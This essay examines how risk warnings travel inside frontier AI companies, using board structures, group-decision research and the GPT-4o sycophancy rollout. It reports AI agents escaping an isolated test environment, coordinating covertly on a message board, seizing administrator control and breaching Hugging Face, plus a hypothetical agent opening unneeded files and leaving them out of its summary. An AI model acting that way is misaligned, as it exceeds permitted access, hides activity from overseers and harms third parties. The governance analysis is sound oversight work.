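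OpenAI added more formal routes in the following weeks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported on 16 September that any employee could now flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour for review by safety and alignment teams. Reviewers sort cases by how much investigation they need. OpenAI will disclose a case within six business days if it is ready, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer. If reviewers decide against disclosing an incident, an employee who disagrees can escalate to senior leadership. Senior leaders therefore have the final say, although they may also face the consequences of disclosure.

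On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are complete evidence-based arguments about risk. If it succeeds, reviewers will see evidence well before a release meeting, while problems are usually easier to fix. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, accordingly treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own protections.

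The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with a background in alignment research is more likely to know what risk information to ask for. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that, under the agreements that let OpenAI restructure, directors making safety and security decisions may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In terms of the Crawford and Sobel model, this rule is meant to reduce the directors' bias, but it doesn't address the bias of the people who brief them.

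### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 called for a governance body to review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. It gave three examples, joined by "and/or": the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both within Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. An evaluator could not tell from this wording which council would hear about her finding, or whether more than one would. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews, which had applied to public launches, to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

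Outsiders have also had some access to information about internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. A board could use a shared assessment like this to compare its company with others, which it can't do reliably from any internal report.

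### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide risk work into three lines of defence. The first is the operating teams, which in an AI company train models and build products. They create the risk and are responsible for controlling it. The second is risk specialists, who set methods and limits and challenge the first line's judgements. The third is internal audit, which is independent of the managers it checks and reports to the board on whether the controls work.

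Each line of defence can give the board a different account of the same agent. Suppose the product team reports that the agent passed all 200 runs and that its access controls are in place. The risk specialists report that the remaining risk is low and within the company's limit. The auditors report that they read a sample of transcripts and found ten runs in which the agent opened files it did not need, only one of which staff had reported. All three reports could be honest, but only the auditors' report gives the directors evidence of how far to trust the other two.

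The evaluator who noticed run 143 could belong to the first or the second line, depending on who she reports to. If she reports to the product lead whose launch she is testing, her finding reaches the board only through the person with the most to lose from it, though the company may call her a risk specialist. Reporting independently through the second line would help, but the people in that line still design the tests, so they cannot check them impartially.

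Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer combines several of these jobs. The officer oversees the policy, receives reports of non-compliance, and approves development and release decisions together with the chief executive. This involves someone with risk expertise in those decisions, but it also means that someone else has to audit the officer's work.

Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, and a third-party review about once a year. The third-party review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its judgements were right. Neither commitment creates a permanent unit that reports to the board.

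In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed both a procedural lapse and a substantive one. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. An auditor could have found the first lapse by checking dates but would have needed technical skill to spot the second. The second was also more dangerous, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought both had posed minimal risk.

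### What an internal auditor would need

Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), argues that these companies should create the third line. Internal auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also lists drawbacks: audits slow people down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefit depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last drawback is probably the most serious at an AI company, where few people understand the tests well and most of those who do helped design them.

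An auditor who received only the final reports would learn little about how information travels. To trace the information about run 143, she would need the original transcript, the evaluator's note, and each later summary with its date and recipients. She would also need to read the closed tickets themselves, because the security team's ticket about the dummy keys looks like a success in any list of resolved cases.

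She would also have to choose the tickets herself. If staff wrongly closed 5% of them, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one of those errors, while a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance. If a manager picks the 50, this calculation doesn't apply, and finding no errors mainly shows that the manager was able to find 50 correctly closed tickets.

Some of this material may soon be easier to get. Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes plans for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff or models. Auditors could use such logs to trace a warning within hours. Anthropic also notes that highly capable AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the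 evidence. In that case, auditors would need some records that no model could alter, and would have to check part of the search by hand.

Staff might also write less if they knew somebody could search everything. At GM, some employees avoided taking notes at safety meetings, so an auditor would have found fewer records of what was discussed there.

### What Anthropic's August report left out

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is long and fairly candid, but it omits a lot. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), put its length at 186 pages. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging safety research.

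Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

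A director who read only the rating would miss why that disagreement matters. If good safeguards keep the risk low, they may also do so for the next model. If the risk is low because the current model lacks some ability, the rating can stop being accurate as soon as a better model arrives. With releases only months apart, the director would need to know the reason for a "low" rating to judge when to ask again.

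The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which makes the rating much less informative. As a hypothetical example, suppose a director initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods return "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also return "low" 10% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" rating reduces her estimate to about 1%. If they return "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, her estimate falls only to about 9%.

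The public version also left out some examples that METR had seen in Anthropic's internal report. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold them, since a description of how a model evaded a monitor might help someone else do it. But the omission made the company look better, and a reader could not have guessed this from the published text.

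Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's redactions are significant. Redactions are significant if they remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust decides whether they are, and all of them have access to the full report. It is hard to judge how a redacted report looks to an outsider after reading the full version. Since 29 April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review whether or not these conditions are met, which seems a better safeguard than the definition.

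Jurkovic and colleagues called their review for METR relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they could not look for anything Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. After Anthropic's feedback, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change any conclusions.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, went further. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR could also state publicly whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

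For an earlier report, from February, Anthropic gave METR its internal review of the document and some monitoring results. Internal criticism is especially valuable to an outside reviewer because it shows which doubts the company already knew about. The reviewer can then check which of those doubts are missing from the final text.

Reviewers who work only from a report cannot find some gaps. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that its safety classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. The disclosure led it to revise its earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons. Experts reviewing the earlier assessment could not have found the gap without testing the filters, because the people who wrote the assessment did not know about it either.

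### How outsiders score the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. It gathers public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies. The July 2025 edition carried these scores for risk governance, which includes who is responsible for risk and who oversees them:

| Company | Risk governance score, July 2025 |
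|---|---|
| Anthropic | 48% |
| OpenAI | 38% |
| xAI | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve substantially by adopting practices that others already use.

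One criterion covers how companies report risk data to senior management and the board. Its score can miss what those reports contain. A company could earn full marks by promising its directors a monthly risk report, even if the report contained only pass rates.

Both ratings measure what companies have published, so a company with excellent practices will score badly if its framework is vague, and a good framework will score well even if nobody follows it. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has replaced the policy that the raters read in 2025. OpenAI moved responsibility for biological and cyber risk into existing teams while its April 2025 framework was still in place, so a score based on that text would not have reflected the change.

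## How do formal reviews and informal talk affect each other?

While a model goes through the official steps before a release, staff also discuss it in chat channels and over lunch. This talk can leave the formal reviewers better informed, or it can settle the decision before they make it.

In conversation, people can raise dangers that a form has no field for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories defined in advance. Run 143 fits no such category, so a reviewer may hear about it only because the evaluator mentioned it to a colleague.

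Talk before a meeting can also help a committee prepare for a decision or settle it in advance. If the evaluator shows her transcript to a committee member on Tuesday, that member can bring good questions to Thursday's meeting. But if the product lead has by then persuaded four of the six members to approve the launch, the meeting is mostly a formality.

Informal talk sometimes replaces the written record. Suppose two managers agree by phone that run 143 is harmless because the keys were dummies, and neither writes down the reason. The next reviewer can see that the matter was closed but can't check the reasoning.

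Formal rules affect how much an informal signal counts. NASA cancelled the request for images of the shuttle Columbia because managers could find no formal requirement for it. By contrast, OpenAI decided in 2025 that testers' impressions could block a release, soon after it withdrew an update that some of its testers had felt uneasy about.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and separate safety tests. Experienced model designers talked to it at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares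 versions of a product by how people rate and use them.

OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block releases. It had researchers working on emotional reliance, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

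The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to withdraw the version completely, a process that took about 24 hours.

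In its first explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. In a longer account on 2 May, it mentioned the testers and described the release as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought a new version of ChatGPT was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

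OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team made its diagnosis in the chat channel while the formal test results recorded only that something felt off. In that case, the people deciding on the release had the weaker warning, even though the more specific one was easy to reach in the chat channel.

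### Was the unease usable evidence?

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, is fairly sympathetic to OpenAI's decision because odd models are common during development, it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with them, and the testers' unease was one of perhaps hundreds of signals. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) disagreed and thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the vibe checks.

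Most of the favourable signals had little bearing on the testers' worry, so counting signals is misleading here. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also used such ratings, among other measures. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model and a better one would both have scored well.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers feel that something is off in 70% of the bad updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that testers feel is off then has a 28% chance of a serious problem, up from 10%. If bad and sound updates are equally likely to do well in an A/B test, a good result does not change that probability.

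These rates are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If testers felt uneasy about 70% of the sound updates too, their unease would provide no evidence. A company can estimate the real rates by logging each hunch before release and checking later whether it was right.

A 28% chance of a serious problem surely justifies a few days of further testing, even if it may not justify abandoning an update. If the employees' account of the Slack channel is right, OpenAI had a specific problem to test for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. By OpenAI's count, it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so holding one back for a week would have caused little disruption.

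OpenAI could therefore have treated the testers' unease as a reason to investigate further. But it describes its choice as whether to withhold the update on subjective flags alone. If a company considers only whether to release or withhold an update, it will nearly always give good metrics more weight than a vague warning.

OpenAI then changed its rules, promising to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process. The promises about blocking launches matter more for problems nobody has anticipated, since a sycophancy test will not catch a different fault. Someone still has to judge how strong a qualitative signal must be to stop a launch.

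The withdrawal only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a late-March version that was also sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate.

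By late April, OpenAI's leaders had the emails, the Model Behavior team had its impressions, researchers were studying emotional reliance, and engineers knew they had added a new reward based on users' ratings. Each made the others more worrying. It is unclear whether anyone involved in the launch decision knew all four.

### What only one member knows

Groups are surprisingly bad at combining such knowledge in a meeting, even though a meeting seems the obvious way to do it. Suppose three people must decide whether to release a model, and there are seven reasons to delay and four to release, all equally good. Each person knows all four reasons to release but only three of the reasons to delay, one that everyone knows and two that the others have never heard.

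Each person arrives knowing four reasons to release and three to delay, so each prefers to release, but together they know seven reasons to delay. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see the best option until the group pools its facts.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether group members share information that the others lack. They asked students at Miami University in Ohio, in groups of four, to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, and B and C had four each. All three had four negative attributes.

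In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read about all four of A's faults but only two of A's eight strengths, though the four members together still had all the information. In one set of these groups, Stasser and Titus arranged the remaining facts to make B look best to every member. In another set, they arranged them to split support between B and C.

| | Everyone has all the facts | Facts split, B looks best | Facts split, B or C looks best |
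|---|---|---|---|
| Members preferring A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members preferring A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups choosing A | 83% of 18 | 24% of 21 | 12% of 17 |

Only 18% of the 38 groups whose facts were split among members chose candidate A, the best one, although the experimenters had told everyone that other members might have different information. Discussion should have raised support for A but slightly reduced it. Stasser and Titus had expected groups divided between candidates B and C to examine the facts more thoroughly, but these groups did no better.

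Two biases explain the result. People bring up what everyone already knows more often than what only they know, which *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, a 2025 experiment with AI facilitators, calls shared information bias. They also bring up facts that favour the option they already like, which the paper calls individual preference bias.

The shared information bias can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose each member of a group has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows. In a group of eight, the chance for the shared fact rises to 94% while the other stays at 30%, so inviting more people to a release meeting can make it harder to draw attention to a fact that only the evaluator knows. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile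 Tasks* points out that shared arguments also get repeated more.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports its finding that groups with split information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information. If that figure compares odds, as such analyses usually do, a group that would succeed 83% of the time with full information would succeed about 38% of the time with split information, which is better than the 1985 result but still poor.

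These experiments show how badly groups can do when the evidence is divided so that members' individual shares mislead them, but not how often that happens in practice. If each member's share points roughly in the right direction, a group can do well without pooling anything. The students also had little at stake. They had to speak from memory because the experimenters collected the candidate descriptions before the discussion, whereas an evaluator can bring her transcript.

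Lobbying before a meeting may also help. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winner had started with at least as many supporters as any other candidate. All seven groups that chose A despite split facts had at least two members who favoured A from the start. This evidence is only suggestive, because those members were grouped by chance and had not been lobbied. Still, an evaluator who wants a committee to take run 143 seriously would probably do well to convince two of its members beforehand.

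### Getting the facts into the room

Asking people to write down their views before a meeting is a common remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of a 2004 research review, says that people who try to recall relevant information beforehand are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

But the students in the 1985 experiment also privately recorded a preference and listed everything they could remember about the candidates before the discussion. When the facts were split among members, most groups still chose the wrong candidate. Members never saw each other's lists, which suggests that writing helps most when someone circulates what was written.

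A study cited in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives its finding in its title, *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*. Committee members should therefore probably share facts before they share preferences. Before a release meeting, each member could send the chair the two or three observations that others are least likely to have, and the chair could list them on one page without names or recommendations.

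Another remedy is to assign people to argue for particular options. *Information sampling and group decision making*, by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, compared this with free discussion and found that groups with advocates discussed more of both shared and unshared information. The increase in unshared information is the useful part. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

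A group can hear a fact and still not consider it properly. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, distinguish discussing information from processing it, and argue that groups need to do both intensively and without bias. A committee that hears about run 143 and moves on within ten seconds has discussed it only nominally. The chair could ask what each new fact would change if it were true, and have the answer recorded in the minutes.

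### Interviewing the engineers

A company can also collect what its staff know. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, has included interviews in its risk process. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) write in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that formal evaluations supply numbers, while model reviews and interviews with engineering teams reveal developers' "intuitive understandings" and early warning signs. Nvidia said it was not developing frontier models at the time, so the process was partly a plan for later.

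Interviews may help overcome the mum effect, because people often pass on bad news once someone asks. An interviewer can also ask about things an engineer did not think worth reporting.

What engineers say could change Nvidia's formal scores considerably. The company rates each hazard on a scale up to 64, using this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

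A reviewer who had only the score sheet might rate the hazard behind run 143 as very unlikely (1), transient (0.5), instantaneous (2), easy to detect (0.5) and random (2). That gives 1 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 6. Suppose the reviewer then learns in an interview that training rewarded the agent for reading every file it could find, and that the agent left the key file out of its summary. The reviewer might raise the frequency to medium (3) and rate the behaviour as hard to detect (1). The score would then be 3 × 2.5 × 3, or 22.5, so the interview would have nearly quadrupled it.

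Nvidia's governance section does not set out who conducts the interviews, how often, or, most seriously, what must happen after a worrying answer. It does say that separate risk teams have the authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions, so an interviewer from one of those teams could presumably act on what she heard. If the interviewer instead writes a summary for someone else, the engineer's intuition may be lost as the information moves up the company.

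Engineers also have to trust the interviewer, because a formal interview depends on their speaking candidly. An engineer who expects her words to appear in a lawsuit will give short, careful answers. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024), a study of AI risk management in British finance, cites research showing that formal risk structures are not enough by themselves and work best alongside a prudent risk culture and interaction between people.

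### Why people avoid writing things down

In American civil lawsuits, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, including emails and chat logs. A written warning shows what someone knew and when, which makes it useful to both colleagues and plaintiffs.

A company should want its staff to write memos about the risks they see, but those memos could also help plaintiffs who sue it. OpenAI's history shows how this could happen. In 2020, employees argued in memos and on Slack about people who were growing attached to chatbots built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested a model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". By November 2025, OpenAI faced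 five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT.

In American law, attorney-client privilege lets companies protect confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, so a court could still ask the evaluator what she saw in run 143. Copying a lawyer into an email does not by itself make the email privileged.

Privilege also affects who inside the company hears about a risk. Sharing a privileged document widely can weaken the protection, so lawyers have reason to limit who receives it. If the evaluator sends her note to the legal department, it may never reach the training team, which could have told her whether training had rewarded the agent for opening files.

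Avoiding a written record is one of several ways in which a company can end up knowing less than it should. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four kinds of harmful practice. Here is how each might look in the case of run 143:

- **Information generation**, or influencing what research happens and how. A manager refuses to pay for 2,000 more runs, so nobody learns how often the agent opens the file.
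- **Information visibility**, or controlling who sees the information inside and outside the company. The transcript goes only to the legal department.
- **Perceived credibility**, or shaping how far people trust the evidence. The release summary calls the evaluator's note "anecdotal".
- **Information acknowledgment**, or avoiding recognition of the risk. Everyone agrees in conversation that the behaviour is odd, but nobody enters it in the risk register.

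All four practices can have innocent explanations. For example, more runs cost money, and a single run is only anecdotal evidence. The practices are therefore hard to prove from outside, and a manager may not notice she is using them. Refusing to generate information does the most lasting damage, because a court can order a company to hand over a document but not the results of a test that nobody ran.

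Litigation eventually exposed the tobacco industry's internal information, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses that this came with devastating consequences for public health and irreversible damage to the companies' reputations. The report argues that openness about safety practices, with independent verification, would help companies that follow robust practices reduce their exposure to lawsuits, though a cautious lawyer might conclude from the tobacco cases that the companies wrote too much down.

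That argument is a good one for careful companies, but the report acknowledges that companies with suspect practices would be the most vulnerable to lawsuits, which gives them the strongest reason to keep quiet. Keeping quiet is also risky, because gaps in the record can count against a company, as they did in the Boeing case.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy response, two of which work against each other. Limiting confidentiality protections would let more people see what a company knows, while expanding legal privileges could make staff more willing to write it down. A law could combine them by shielding an evaluator's tentative analysis from use in lawsuits while requiring the company to disclose the test results. The hard part would be stopping companies from labelling every embarrassing result as tentative analysis.

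### What happens to candour when everything is on record

The objection to recording every conversation is that people who know they are on record will speak frankly elsewhere, such as on a walk or in a private messaging app. The company's records would then consist of guarded remarks.

The strength of the objection depends on how many doubts staff stop voicing when they are recorded, and how much more often recorded doubts reach a decision maker. Nobody seems to have measured either at AI companies. Suppose staff have 100 doubts about a model. In unrecorded conversation they voice 60, and one in ten of those reaches a decision maker, which makes 6. If the company records everything, they voice only 30, but auditors can search the archive and three in ten reach a decision maker, which makes 9. In this example, recording brings more doubts to decision makers as long as staff still voice more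 than 20.

The total can mislead, though, because recording would discourage some doubts more than others. People will still report a failed test, but they are more likely to stop saying that a model feels slightly off, which was the only warning OpenAI says its testers gave about GPT-4o's update. Nine clear doubts, most of which would have reached a decision maker anyway, could be less useful than six that include a couple of vague ones.

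A company could record only what comes out of an informal conversation. After talking about run 143 over coffee, the evaluator and her colleague could enter one line in the risk register: the agent opened a key file it did not need, nobody knows why, and a named person will find out by Friday. Neither of them has to put a half-formed theory on record, and the release committee can see that the question is still open.

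## What happened to the early signs before OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had come across signs of trouble three times in the preceding six weeks. The company described them in a 37-page technical report on 26 August, which shows what some people knew on particular dates, but not always whom they told.

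In September, the *New York Times* reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of tests, and that the executives had put the schedule first. This differs from the failure OpenAI described, in which information known to some staff never reached the people responsible for responding.

### Three signs in six weeks

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and had not given many of them internet access. During training in May, some began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, which the company calls a message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

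| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI has not described any response |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
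| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | Told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

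On-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June. Eight days later, on 5 July, the board's existence and significance were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", according to OpenAI. Either nobody passed the finding on to those leaders, or it reached them in a form that made little impression.

The response of 5 July was otherwise quick and competent. Within about a day, staff had revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and brought a rebuilt service online. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild incidentally wiped the message board, removing the most visible sign of the other problem. By just after midnight on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and they set up a new message board later that day.

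OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is more self-critical than the report but less complete. In the report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post it writes "should have". But the post's timeline of sixteen events omits the alert of 27 June, so someone relying on the timeline would not learn that staff had looked into the agents' activity and let the test continue.

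### Learning of the breach from the victim

The agents did most of the damage at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was asking as a possible victim itself.

The alert on 19 July did not point to Hugging Face either. Responders made the connection the next day, when they found the credentials and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. As in the disasters Turner studied, the decisive facts were in separate places. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name. If Hugging Face found it before 17 July, the two companies were in contact for three days before either mentioned the clue that linked them.

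### The e-mails about monitoring

According to a *New York Times* report carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the two employees wrote to top executives "months before" the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

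The executives replied, so "ignored" is not quite the right word. They may also have had a good reason to hurry, since postponing tests can leave staff working with a model whose abilities nobody has measured, but the answer they reportedly gave was about the release date.

Better monitoring also may not have taken much time. OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many of its main training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the breach. The weakness employees had complained about was real, and these monitors could have reduced it.

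According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese rendering of the *Times* report, the two employees said staff had raised similar concerns for months and the company had ignored them or acted too slowly. Employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. The report does not name the executives who answered the e-mails.

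OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all security reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that it was improving its practices but needed to move faster. In 凤凰网's account, he neither disputed nor explained the exchange with the two employees.

In July, an outside security firm, Hacktron, warned OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey reportedly wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was pitiful how far the firm's researchers had gone to prove their point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

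Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, had a different experience with Stuckey. In September, Wardle's team reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. The report sat in OpenAI's official programme for reporting security flaws until Wardle contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who responded promptly.

Neither episode shows how OpenAI treated its own staff. But Wardle's report stalled in a formal channel and progressed only when he used an informal one, so pointing to internal channels does little to answer people who say nobody acts on their reports.

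Some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). That makes the e-mails look less like an isolated lapse, though the earlier concerns were about the company's security in general, not the monitoring of agents.

### Why the tests continued

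Some security specialists read the report as an account of failed incident response (IANS, *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026). The cause of that failure is less clear. Staff may have lacked rules for escalating what they saw, the research and security teams may have been too separate, or people may have misunderstood the signs or put the schedule first.

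OpenAI's remedies suggest that it lacked clear rules. The company promises to specify when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. An on-call engineer who had doubts on 27 June may not have known whether she had the authority to stop the test. But the matter reached leaders on 5 July and the tests resumed anyway, so escalation alone would not have been enough. The promise of new rules is also fairly weak evidence that missing rules were a cause, because rules are among the easiest things for a company to promise.

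Distance between teams could explain what happened in late May. OpenAI writes that recognising this kind of behaviour can take expertise from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams, and an observation made in one of them could easily have stayed there. But OpenAI has not identified the "internal team", so it is only a guess that its members were researchers and that the security staff never heard from them. Distance does not explain 27 June well, because the same responders could see both the security alert and the message board that day.

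Misunderstanding could explain what happened on all three dates. The tests measured hacking ability, so suspicious network activity that turned out to come from a test could look like the test working as intended. On-call staff may have treated "it's one of our evaluations" as a reason to relax, much as GM's engineers did with "customer convenience". On 5 July, responders had a definite problem in the outage and the software flaw, and they solved it. The flaw belonged to a familiar category, with an established way of reporting it to the software's maker, but no such category existed for agents that were cooperating when they should have been working alone. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident.

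This explanation is also the most favorable to OpenAI, because it involves no one knowingly taking a risk, and it rests on the company's own account. It can't explain the e-mails, because two employees had understood that the monitoring was inadequate and had said so.

Schedule pressure is the only explanation for which outsiders have seen documents from before the breach, but its connection to the breach is looser than it may seem. The model that drove the intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no launch date to meet. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. Nobody has reported that the schedule influenced the on-call staff on 27 June or whoever restarted the tests on 7 July. The restart came two days after a serious security incident, which could mean that staff were in a hurry or that they believed they had fixed the fault.

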